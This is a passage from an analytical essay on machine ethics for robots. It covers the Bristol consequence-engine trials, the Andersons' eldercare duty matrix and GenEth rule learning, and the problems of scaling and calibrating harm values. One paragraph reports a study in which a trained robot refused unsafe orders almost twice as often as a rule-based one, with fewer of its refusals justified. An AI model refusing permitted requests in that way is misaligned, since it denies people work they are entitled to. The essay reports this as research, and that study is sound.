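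Vanderelst and Winfield say that they chose the numbers 10 and 0.25 arbitrarily and that other values give qualitatively similar results. That is plausible for these four tests, because the software mainly had to distinguish a proxy that reached the dangerous table from one that stopped short of it, which almost any rising curve would let it do. But the numbers also determine where the danger zone ends. Raising the midpoint from 0.25 m to 0.5 m would move the threshold from 0.36 m to 0.61 m, and the robot would then treat someone half a metre from the danger as being at risk.

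### Two proxy humans and a Nao

The preprint also includes a test that the published article leaves out. Vanderelst and Winfield sent one proxy to table A and another to table B, and made both tables dangerous. When they made one proxy walk faster, the robot saved the slower one, which was further from danger. They thought that a reasonable robot would first save the person closest to danger and then try to save the other. In ten more trials, they set both proxies to the same speed, and the robot still went to whichever one random variation had made slower.

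The cause was that the software added the safety values of the two proxies and chose the single action with the highest total. Suppose the robot can stop the slower proxy 1 m from danger or the faster one 0.4 m from danger, and the proxy it doesn't stop reaches the dangerous table. The total is about 1.08 for saving the slower proxy and 0.89 for saving the faster one, so the robot goes to the slower one. The robot might have had time to stop the faster proxy first and then the slower one, but the formula evaluates only one action at a time and does not count a second rescue. Vanderelst and Winfield acknowledged that this behaviour could be considered unethical and that they had not foreseen it.

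Dithering also reappeared. Winfield describes five trials in which the Nao started midway between the two danger zones. In three, it moved towards one proxy and then switched to the other. He calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and attributes the switching partly to the engine's continuous re-evaluation.

Both problems come from judging each action separately. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), a mathematical framework that lists consequence engines among its closest predecessors, proposes evaluating a machine's behaviour over time and keeping a running total of its deviations from acceptable conduct. The running total would not make a robot finish a rescue, but a robot that evaluated sequences of actions could compare saving the faster person first with saving the slower person first, which the Nao's software could not do.

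### What tests with proxy humans leave out

The proxies behaved almost exactly as the engine predicted. The Nao's simulation modelled the proxy as walking in a straight line and stopping within 0.5 m of the robot, and the experimenters had programmed the proxy to stop at that distance. The e-puck proxy likewise turned away whenever another robot came close. A real person might step around the robot, push past it or trip over it. The experiments therefore show that the robots chose suitable actions when their model of the other party was roughly right, but they provide little evidence about how often such a model would be right about people.

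Winfield describes another experiment, in which two robots with the same consequence engine approached each other, each assuming that the other would keep going straight. They passed without difficulty in four of the five runs. In the other run, they turned into each other's path at the same time and did a brief "dance", as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past. The assumption worked well for a proxy human that did not plan, but it was less reliable when the other robot was also making predictions.

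The Nao tests also gave the robot plenty of time. The proxy walked at about 0.03 m per second and the robot at about 0.08, more than twice as fast. A person walking at 1 m per second would cross the 3 m arena in 3 seconds. The ethical layer would run only about three times in that period, and the robot could not have caught up with the person.

Neither robot had to find people or hazards for itself. Overhead cameras tracked the Naos by reflective beads on their helmets. The e-puck also received its own position and H's position from a camera system, and its simulations ran on a laptop. The e-puck could not respond to changes in the environment because its world model was pre-programmed. Winfield told the electronics magazine Elektor that accurate sensing was one of the hard problems still to be solved and that a practical ethical robot was a long way off.

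The tests had few trials. Even if a robot succeeds in all five independent trials of a test, its true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. Larger tests would cost more, and Nallur points out that checking whether such a robot's ethical judgements are correct already takes expensive and careful experiments.

Nobody could get hurt in these arenas either, because the holes and dangers were virtual. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) warns against presenting measurements such as force or displacement as direct evidence about human injury. By that standard, the Bristol results show only where the robots went and how close they came to a marked spot. If a robot stopped someone on a hard pavement, that person might fall and be injured, and no measurement in these trials would have detected it.

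### Later versions and studies with people

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the e-puck or Nao trials, and there seems to be no published trial in which a robot of this kind physically kept a real person from harm. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, said that no ethical robots were in real-world use yet and that any were unlikely for some years.

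In one follow-up, the Bristol group altered the values so that the robot competed with the proxy human or acted aggressively towards it. The group's most substantial extension was *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues. They argued that in most settings a robot could not use a grid of candidate actions, because dividing up the space would be hard and evaluating every option would take too much computing. In their version, the ordinary controller first proposes its usual tasks. If the simulation predicts that all of them would let the human come too close to danger, a planner adds three places where the robot could intercept the human. One is the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along it.

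Bremner and colleagues also stopped combining everything into one number, because that made the robot's decisions harder for people to understand and for software to check. Their robot compares the options on separate measures, in the order of Asimov's laws. They added two lower-priority rules for choosing between interceptions. If the person is still far from danger, the robot prefers the place where it will wait longest for her, which leaves room for errors in the forecast. If she is close to danger, it prefers the shortest walk, because it may fall while walking. These rules allow for some of the uncertainty that the earlier robots ignored. But the human was still a proxy who moved in straight lines, and the robot assumed that she did not know which objects were dangerous.

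Some recent work still checks whether a robot's actions are safe but no longer has the robot rescue people. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose software predicts a risk score for its current task. The arm carries out the task if the score is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe pose. The evaluation used simulated task descriptions that varied in risk and in the distance between the arm and people. This design can stop the arm from hurting someone, but it would not lead a robot to intervene when a person is walking towards a hole, because it doesn't compare alternative actions.

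Recent studies with real people have mostly looked at disobedience. *When Robots Say No* (2025) simulated robots that received unsafe orders. The unsafe rate was 70.2% for a robot that always complied, 25.8% for one that refused risky orders by a simple rule, and 0.5% for one trained by trial and error. But the trained robot refused almost twice as often as the rule-based one, and a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78% versus 91%). The researchers also asked 54 people, average age 22, to read ten short scenarios and rate the robot's response, which was either to comply, to refuse out of concern for people, or to suggest a safer alternative.

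Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked 200 online participants how robots should respond to unethical commands. The results supported earlier findings from a small group of students that a robot's reply should be proportionate to the seriousness of the command and should use only some of the strategies people use with each other. Such studies could help designers decide how a robot should refuse an order, as the Nao briefly had to do in its last test. They do not test how people react when a robot steps into their path.

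## How can a table cover duties other than preventing injury?

The numbers in the 2014 table measure only danger. A robot that looks after an elderly person can treat them badly without endangering anyone, for example by failing to give a medication reminder or by reporting a private decision to a nurse. A designer can cover such cases by giving the table a column for each duty instead of one for each party.

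Computer scientist Michael Anderson (University of Hartford), philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (University of Connecticut) and Vincent Berenz (Max Planck Institute) took this approach with a Nao, the humanoid robot that the Bristol group also used. Their 2018 paper, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, describes both a simulated and a real version.

### Six actions and seven duties

The robot chooses among six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage with the patient, warn a patient who doesn't comply, notify a human overseer, or seek a task. Each action has seven duty values, integers that show how far it satisfies (positive) or violates (negative) a duty. Higher values are better, the reverse of the 2014 scale. The example below is from the slides *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), which don't include the totals in the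 last column.

| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Minimise non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
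| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The software fills in the matrix from ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two show whether the battery is low or full. Three show whether a medication reminder is due, whether the robot has given it, and whether the patient has refused the medicine. Three more show whether the patient has stayed still for too long, is engaged, or has had no interaction. The last two show whether the robot has warned the patient and whether the patient ignored the warning. In the example, the first column fits a moment when a reminder is due, since reminding the patient honours the commitment and every other action breaks it. The second column looks like that of a robot with a low battery. Charging gets a 1, while reminding, engaging and seeking a task get −1, presumably because they keep the robot away from its charger. Warning and notifying would also keep it away,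 but they get 0, and the slides don't explain the difference.

The numbers depend directly on the robot's perceptions, without a consequence engine. The Bristol robots at least predicted where a person would walk. With this table, a designer who gives notifying a −2 for autonomy decides in advance how much the patient will mind, and has to make 42 such decisions for each combination of perceptions.

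The column closest to the 2014 table, harm to the patient, contains only zeros. A robot that considered only injury would have no reason to prefer any of the six actions, so the choice in this example depends entirely on the extra duties.

### From the matrix to an action

A plain sum doesn't identify a single best action either, because charge, remind and seek task tie at −1 and the other three actions are lower. The robot's selection rule, which Anderson and colleagues call a principle, picks remind. It compares two actions at a time and determines whether the first is ethically preferable to the second, so the software can use it to sort all six and take the top one.

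The slides show that the principle selects remind, but not what the principle contains. Simpler rules would give the same result. With a weight of 2 on commitments and 1 on everything else, remind totals 0, and the next-best actions, charge and seek task, each total −2. A precedence rule that put commitments first would also select remind, because remind is the only action with a positive number in that column. The example illustrates the method well, but the reason to use anything more elaborate than weights has to come from the Andersons' earlier work.

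Anderson, Anderson and Armen began with a form of weighted sum. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006) describes their program Jeremy, which applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. A user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring each person, from 2 to −2, and how likely this was. The program converted the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplied it by the pleasure score and added up the results for everyone affected. The researchers gave up this approach because it can permit violating a person's rights if the total is high enough, for example by killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

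They turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed seven "prima facie" duties in 1930. People should try to fulfil a prima facie duty unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross's list includes keeping promises, making amends, doing good and avoiding harm, and he accepted that others might change it. He also held that a person whose duties conflict should decide by intuition. The 2006 article objects that this allows people to rationalise whatever they feel like doing. A robot has no intuition to consult, so its designers must supply a rule for conflicts.

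### How GenEth finds a rule

The Andersons wrote software that derives this rule from ethicists' judgements about particular cases, rather than writing the rule themselves. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes the method in detail. The software, GenEth, uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for a logical rule that accepts every positive example and no negative ones. It needs only a handful of cases, unlike systems that learn values from large datasets.

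In each case, an ethicist chooses the better of two actions. GenEth subtracts the duty values of the worse action from those of the better one and uses the differences as the positive example. It subtracts in the opposite order to make the negative example.

The paper's main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into another lane that is clear, and the ethicist prefers to leave the driver in control. In case 2, nothing is ahead but the driver has been drifting in and out of the lane, and the ethicist prefers that the car take control.

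| | Prevent collision | Stay in lane | Respect driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 1, take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 1, better minus worse | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Case 2, take control | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2, leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Case 2, better minus worse | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A rule in GenEth consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a lower bound for every difference. The duty values in these cases run from −1 to 1, so the differences run from −2 to 2. GenEth starts with all the bounds at −2, so the rule accepts everything, including the negative example from case 1, (0, 0, −2). GenEth then raises the bounds until that example no longer passes. Raising the bound for autonomy to −1 is enough. After one case, an action therefore counts as preferable to another if its autonomy value is at most 1 point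 lower.

Case 2 breaks this rule in both directions. The rule rejects the ethicist's choice, (0, 2, −2), because autonomy is 2 points lower, and it accepts the opposite choice, (0, −2, 2). GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds. It raises the bounds for lane and autonomy to −1, which excludes both negative examples but also excludes the positive example from case 2. To bring that one back, it adds a second clause. The new rule is:

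(lane difference ≥ −1 and autonomy difference ≥ −1) or lane difference ≥ 1

In GenEth, the table of duties grows along with the rule. Case 3, in which the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, adds a duty to keep to the speed limit and a duty to prevent imminent harm to persons. In case 4, the driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. The ethicist found the range from −1 to 1 too narrow for this case, so GenEth widened it to run from −2 to 2 for collisions and harm. If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with identical numbers, the software reports a contradiction. They must then find a duty they overlooked or make finer distinctions within an existing one.

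After six cases, one action is preferable to another if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is at least 1 point better for staying in lane.
- It is at least 1 point better for preventing a collision.
- It is at least 1 point better for preventing harm to persons.
- It is at least 1 point better for keeping to the speed limit and at most 1 point worse for preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse for each of lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

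This rule fits all six judgements, but it fails in a fairly ordinary emergency. Suppose a person steps into the road, the driver stays in lane, and the car could take control and swerve. Swerving is preferable under the third condition because it better prevents harm. Staying in lane is preferable under the first because it better meets the duty to stay in lane. The rule therefore makes each action preferable to the other. If the software treats that as a tie, it gives staying in lane the same priority as protecting a person's life.

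Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover every interaction between the duties, and they expect further cases to refine the rule. Adding a case like this one would fix the rule. But GenEth reports contradictions only between the cases it already has, so the gap would remain until somebody thought of the swerve.

### The case against linear weights

A designer could instead give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. Weights of 1 for collisions, 2 for lane, 1 for autonomy, 1 for speed and 2 for harm give the ethicist's answer in all six driving cases.

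Anderson and Anderson nevertheless write that they formally proved that linear weights can't capture the relationships between duties, citing *MedEthEx* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006). MedEthEx is a program that advises a health worker whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The longer article of the same year, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, covers the argument about weights in only one sentence, but it also contains the program's four training cases, two of which are enough to reconstruct a proof.

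In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, although it would almost certainly cure an infection that is otherwise likely to kill him. The right answer is to accept his decision, because it is fully autonomous. In the other, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months relatively free of pain. The right answer is to try again to persuade him, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer.

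| | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic, accept minus try again | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Chemotherapy, try again minus accept | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Let h, g and a be the weights on preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy. For a weighted sum to give the right answer about the antibiotic, 3a must be greater than 4(h + g). For the chemotherapy, h + g must be greater than a, so 4(h + g) must be greater than 4a. Together, these conditions require 3a to be greater than 4a, which is impossible if a is positive, so no set of positive weights fits both judgements.

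The principle that MedEthEx learned handles both kinds of refusal correctly. Under it, the health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any avoidable harm or a severe loss of benefit, but should accept a fully autonomous refusal whatever the medical consequences. Autonomy works here more like an on/off condition than a quantity, and a weighted sum with a short scale handles such conditions badly.

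However, the proof depends on the scale being so short. A fully autonomous decision gets a 2 for autonomy and a less autonomous one gets a 1, so they differ by only one point. If the first got a 7 instead, weights of 6 for harm, 3 for good and 5 for autonomy would match the learned principle in all 18 cases that the dilemma allows. The Andersons' result therefore rules out weights for these duties on this five-point scale, but not weights in general. A designer who wanted to use a weighted sum would have to choose the 7 to get the desired answers, which is hardly more principled than writing the exception as a rule.

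Rules made of clauses are also easier to explain than sums. The robot's software can justify an action by presenting the clause that favoured it and the cases behind that clause. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) develops this into a formal method for explaining actions, based on argumentation. With a weighted sum, the explanation would be that one total was higher than another. A comparable case is more useful to a patient who wants to know why the robot called a nurse, if the patient agrees with the verdict in that case.

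### A test with five ethicists

To check the learned rules, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Its 28 multiple-choice questions covered reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the output of the rules in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the rules.

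The result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, 17 of the 28 questions (about 60%) were training cases, which GenEth builds its rules to fit perfectly. The answers to those questions show that outside ethicists mostly shared the project's judgements, but not that the rules extend to new situations. Second, one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the software on all 28 questions. Without that person, agreement falls slightly, to 95 of 112 answers (85%). Only 44 of the 140 answers came from an outside ethicist responding to a new question.

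The dilemmas GenEth handles also have only two possible actions, whereas the eldercare robot has to rank six. With two actions, guessing at random would match about half the answers.

The Andersons suggest that rewording the questions to emphasise the ethical features more could raise the score. That might clear up some misunderstandings, but it would also make the test easier. GenEth receives each case as a list of duty values that somebody has already worked out, while a robot in a care home has to recognise for itself that a refusal is based on a false belief. If the questions pointed out the relevant feature, the ethicists wouldn't have to recognise it for themselves either.

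The ethicists disagreed most about reconsidering treatment, the dilemma that MedEthEx addresses. The judgements that rule out linear weights therefore come from the most disputed of the four areas. For MedEthEx, the researchers took these judgements from the project's own ethicist and from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. If an ethicist thought that the worker should leave the cancer patient alone, one of the two conditions in the proof would no longer hold.

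### Do people agree about what the duties mean?

The method relies on consensus. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. This is plausible for the clearest cases, since hardly anyone thinks a care robot should let its battery run flat or forget a patient's medicine. Anderson and Anderson add that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus.

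Anderson and Anderson's evidence for consensus comes from ethicists, who are used to thinking in terms such as autonomy and harm. Engineers assign the numbers in a working robot, and the results affect carers and patients. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviewed 43 publications on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes, and found that a single value can cover opposite concerns. Under autonomy, they list the hope that a robot will make people independent of other humans and the fear that people will come to depend on the robot, physically or emotionally. Under equality, they list a demand that the robot treat everyone the same and a complaint that robots are not personalised.

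The eldercare matrix has only one column for autonomy. Reminding the patient gets 0 there, which could mean that a reminder has no effect on autonomy. It could also mean that the patient can now manage without a nurse but has stopped keeping track of the pills, and that the two effects cancel out. These situations are very different for the patient, and splitting the column in two would at least distinguish them. Abbo and colleagues reviewed publications by researchers from North America and Western Europe, so they may well have missed other meanings of autonomy.

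Landuyt (2026), in *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, found a similar split within one project, where robotics engineers and caregivers used the same words for different things. For this Delft thesis, Landuyt worked at a company developing a navigation system for Tiago, a wheeled care robot, and interviewed 19 people, including people from both groups.

| Value | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
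| Attentiveness | Reading a patient's body language | Detecting obstacles with sensors |
| Responsibility | Relieving staff of work | Being liable if the system fails |
| Reciprocity | Having coffee together as part of care | An optional extra |
| Justice | Not excluding older people | One general solution for everyone |

If these engineers filled in the eldercare matrix, they might count a spoken reminder as interaction with the patient, but the nurses might not, since one said she preferred care that included the coffee. Both groups could agree that the robot has a duty to prevent loneliness and still put different numbers in the column.

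Landuyt then showed 20 people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, two ways for the robot to move among people. The standard software kept to a straight line and reacted late, while the alternative moved aside early and smoothly. People from the hospital overwhelmingly preferred the standard version because they valued its predictability. People in the care home favoured the alternative, so behaviour that seemed safe in the hospital could seem rude there.

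This is a small study of one company and one robot. Only four of the interviewees were engineers from the firm, and Landuyt does not claim that all nurses and engineers think this way. The study also concerns how a robot moves down a corridor, which is very different from deciding whether to report a refused pill. But corridors ought to be an easy case for the Andersons' claim. If people in two care settings want different things from a robot that only has to get past them, they are unlikely to agree more readily about medication.

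Explicit duty values help when people disagree, because they make the disagreement visible. A nurse could read the eldercare matrix and object to a particular cell. By contrast, in the navigation code that Landuyt inherited, the weight on keeping a consistent course around people was 5.5 times the weight on progress towards the goal, and nobody could adjust either weight without editing the source code.

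GenEth could also use the difference between the hospital and the care home. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, they contradict each other, and adding a feature that distinguishes them, such as how much of a hurry people are in, resolves the contradiction. This would work only if the project collected judgements from both places, and the published test consulted only ethicists. Researchers have begun to gather suitable material. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential homes to see how older adults, caregivers and robots express or undermine the values of care in practice.

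Adding more columns would not settle some disagreements. The Andersons argue that a machine should not decide such questions, and they regard reconsidering treatment as too sensitive for an autonomous system. Yet refused medication is one of the eldercare robot's ten perceptions, and warning the patient and notifying the overseer are two of its six actions. The designer still has to decide whether the robot tells someone or keeps quiet after a patient refuses.

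## What do the numbers mean, and can they be calibrated?

A nurse and an engineer can agree that a fall is worse than a bump but disagree about how much worse. The 4 and the 10 in the 2014 table encode both which harm is worse and by how much. The size of the gap can affect what the robot does if its selection rule adds the values up, but not if the rule uses only their order.

### Which rules need which scale

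The psychologist S. S. Stevens divided measurement scales into four kinds, based on which arithmetic makes sense on each. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses this classification to explain what goes wrong when engineers calculate with ratings.

| Scale | What the numbers show | Example | Selection rules that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Kinds of fruit | None |
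| Ordinal | Order | Places in a race | The 2014 rule; a precedence rule with one person and one robot |
| Interval | Order and differences | Temperature in Celsius | A weighted sum |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Weight | A sum over several people that leaves out those who are safe |

Under the 2014 rule and the simple precedence rule, the robot only looks for the lowest number in a column. A designer could replace 0, 4 and 10 with 0, 1 and 2, or with 0, 9 and 10, and the robot would do the same thing.

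A weighted sum needs an interval scale because it offsets a loss in one column with a gain in the other. The step from 0 to 4 for the robot has to be comparable with the step from 10 to 4 for the human. The position of zero doesn't matter, since adding 5 to every value in a column raises every total by the same amount. GenEth's rules also need an interval scale, because they compare differences between duty values.

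The scale's zero point matters when the software adds up harm to several people and leaves out anyone who is safe. In Dennis and colleagues' grid world, the model reported collisions and falls but nothing for people who were unharmed. Suppose a robot has to bump two people to keep a third from falling into the hole. Each bump counts as 4 and the fall as 10, so the filter chooses the bumps, which total 8. If the designer adds 3 to every value on the scale, the bumps total 14 and the fall counts as 13, so the filter lets the third person fall. Including the safe people would prevent this, because both totals would then cover three people and rise by the same amount, to 17 for the bumps and 19 for the fall.

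### Changing a 4 to a 6

Nothing in the 2014 paper requires the collision to be rated 4. Another designer could rate it 6 for both parties. A collision would still be worse than staying safe and better than falling, and the precedence rule would still send the robot ahead right, because 6 would be the lowest number in the human column. Adding the human and robot ratings with equal weights would give a different result.

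| Action | Total if a collision is 4 | Total if a collision is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead | 20 | 20 |
| Ahead right | 8 | 12 |
| Stand still | 10 | 10 |

With a 6, ahead left and standing still have the lowest total, so the robot keeps away and the person falls.

In his 2025 talk, Winfield described the action "ahead right" both as the least unsafe outcome for the proxy human and as the action with the lowest combined values. Both descriptions fit the published table only because it scores the collision as 4. If the score were 6, only a robot programmed to follow the first description would intervene.

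### Three bumps and one fall

When several people are involved, a precedence rule depends on the sizes of the numbers too. Dennis and colleagues' filter would let one person fall (rated 10) to spare three others a collision (rated 4 each, 12 in total). If the designer had rated a collision 3, the total would be 9 and the robot would prevent the fall instead.

On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 10, where death gets a 10, the mildest harm that counts at all gets a 1, so eleven mild harms outweigh one death. Hardly anyone would defend that result, but it is difficult to avoid on such a short scale. A longer scale only raises the number of mild harms needed to outweigh a serious one. If a fall counts as 1,000 and a bump as 4, it takes 251 bumps to outweigh a fall. A designer who thinks that no number of bumps could justify a death can't express this by adding up finite values. The software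 would have to compare deaths first and count bumps only to break a tie.

Because Winfield and colleagues' scale combines likelihood with severity, it can also give two people the same score when one is in more danger. If one person is certain to fall into the hole and another has a 60% chance of falling, both get a 10, so the scores give a robot that can reach only one of them no basis for choosing the person who is certain to fall. A middle value such as 4 is just as ambiguous, since it could mean a certain bruise or a small chance of death, and a designer may well want the robot to treat those differently.

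### The dispute over risk matrices

Safety specialists have argued about a similar table, the risk matrix, since well before the Bristol experiments. One axis shows how often a hazard occurs and the other how severe it is, with a few categories on each. Each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. The World Health Organization uses risk matrices for acute public health events, and US military standard 882C contains one.

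Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, observed that little research had checked whether risk matrices improve decisions, and he showed that they can rank hazards in the wrong order. Krisper retells his example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and one that spills 10 pounds once a week. Under the military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency. The small spill counts as negligible in severity and the large one as marginal or critical, so the matrix gives the small leak a medium priority and the large leak a high one. But at five ounces an hour, the small leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

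The ranking goes wrong because one frequency category covers both events that happen five times an hour and events that happen once a week. Critics call this range compression. A robot's table has the same weakness if a score of 10 covers everything from a probable broken ankle to certain death.

Risk matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) restates Cox's argument with a two-by-two matrix. A hazard is a medium risk if either its frequency or its severity is high, and a low risk if neither is. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, "high" means above 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity.

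| Severity | Frequency | Risk (severity × frequency) | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.09 | Medium |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |

The matrix ranks these two hazards in the wrong order, and it does the same for any other medium and low hazard that fit the formula. Ranking them at random would be more accurate. The hazards for robots that work near people probably follow a similar pattern, with frequent small bumps and very few fatal falls.

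Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but no infection that the matrix rated low carried more risk than one it rated medium. The researchers found such a reversal only after they added four artificial data points generated from a curve fitted to the real ones. However, the matrix gave the same low rating to infections whose risks differed by a factor of about 1,000.

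They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. Other defenders hold similar views. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues to deal with first. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, values the discussion that a matrix prompts, sometimes more than the rating itself. In another article, Talbot objects that critics tend to examine poorly defined matrices in isolation from the information that people feed into them. It may also be possible to repair the method. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes a framework for hazard warnings that works from probabilistic forecasts and includes a way to check the warnings afterwards.

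These defences are fair for a tool used in meetings, where someone can notice that a rating looks wrong and overrule it, but not for a robot that turns the ratings directly into movement. They also support using a consequence table while people are designing the robot, because a nurse who sees that three bumps outweigh a death in the table will probably object.

Vatanpour and colleagues also quote a warning from an international standard on risk assessment that a matrix can't show how many low risks equal a medium one. The 2015 filter does that kind of addition whenever it compares several bumps with a fall.

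### Where better numbers could come from

A designer who needs more than a ranking of consequences could borrow measurements from medicine, car safety, industrial robotics or economics, but each field measures something different.

**Injury scales** grade harm by its medical consequences. Vatanpour and colleagues adapted a five-grade version of the UK National Health Service's scale and gave each grade a number so that they could calculate risks.

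| Grade | Harm to the patient | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Minimal injury, little or no treatment | 10 |
| Low | Minor injury, 1–3 extra days in hospital | 100 |
| Medium | Moderate injury, 4–15 extra days | 1,000 |
| High | Long-term disability, more than 15 extra days | 10,000 |
| Very high | Death or multiple permanent injuries | 100,000 |

On this scale a death counts 10,000 times as much as a minimal injury, whereas a fatal fall in the 2014 table counts 2.5 times as much as a bump. Vatanpour and colleagues used powers of ten because their data covered a wide range, and they did not ask anyone to compare a death with a bruise. The 10,000 is therefore no better established than the 2.5, but a robot designed to add up harms would behave very differently depending on which ratio it used.

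The grades also show that "collision" is too broad to have a single value. A bump that doesn't hurt a healthy adult could break an elderly patient's hip and keep her in hospital for weeks, which would raise the harm from the lowest grade to the second highest. Some of the grades already account for the number of patients, so software that added grades across people would count the number of patients twice.

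Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rank each hazardous situation by its severity, by how often or how long the vehicle is exposed to it, and by how well someone could control it. According to Krisper, they add the three ranks to find the safety level the design must meet. A borderline rank can add a lot of work, because lowering the result from level D to level C halves the development effort.

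Krisper describes these ranks as ordinal, but also as logarithmic, meaning that each step up multiplies the underlying value. If every step multiplied it by the same factor, adding a severity rank to an exposure rank would make sense, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying severity by exposure. Adding different people's severity ranks still wouldn't make sense. If each step is a factor of 10, three people harmed at rank 1 suffer 30 units of harm in total, which is about rank 1.5, but adding their ranks gives 3, which stands for 1,000 units.

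**Contact limits** come closest to measuring the collision in the 2014 table. They apply to collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, usually without a fence. IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, explains that ISO 10218-2:2025 limits the pressure and force of a contact. The pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and the force limits for broad contact, such as with a padded arm. The consultancy also distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away.

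According to The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporates requirements from ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate specification for collaborative robots. ANSI's *ISO/TS 15066 / ISO 10218-1 / ISO 10218-2* still offers the 2016 specification in a package with the new standards. These rules are for industrial robots, and the scope statement in ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes healthcare. A designer could therefore borrow the limits for an eldercare robot but couldn't claim that the standard covers that robot.

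Force is on a ratio scale, so 100 newtons is twice 50 newtons. Harm isn't proportional to force, because doubling a very gentle push may still cause no injury. A designer can therefore use a force limit to judge whether a bump is likely to hurt someone, which could justify a 0 or a low number in that cell. The limit provides no number for the fall, which doesn't involve contact with the robot.

**Money** would put every harm in one unit. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest using it this way for self-driving cars. They note that government agencies already use a "value of statistical life" to put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million. If a robot costs $20,000 to replace, one death is as bad as the loss of 580 robots. The 2014 table gives both losses a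 10, so a weighted sum would have to weight the human column 580 times as heavily as the robot column to match.

That ratio is useful for deciding how much danger a robot should accept. It may not apply to the person at the hole, because the official figure is a value for small risks spread over many people, and she is one particular person in immediate danger.

None of these measurements settles a trade-off between people. Suppose the robot can reach the person at the hole only by pushing a bystander aside with more force than the limit allows. The limit shows that the bystander might get hurt, but the designer still has to decide whether the robot may hurt him to save her. Pushing her with the same force is easier to justify because she benefits. Putting a price on each injury doesn't account for this difference, because the price of an injury is the same whoever suffers it and for whatever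 reason.

### Testing how much a value matters

A designer who can't find the right value can at least check whether it matters through sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and seeing when the result changes. With a weighted sum, this can show how bad a collision may be before the robot stops intervening. If a collision has the same value c for both parties and the human column has weight w, the robot intervenes when c is less than 10w / (1 + w).

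| Weight on the human (w) | The robot intervenes if a collision is below |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 9.1 |

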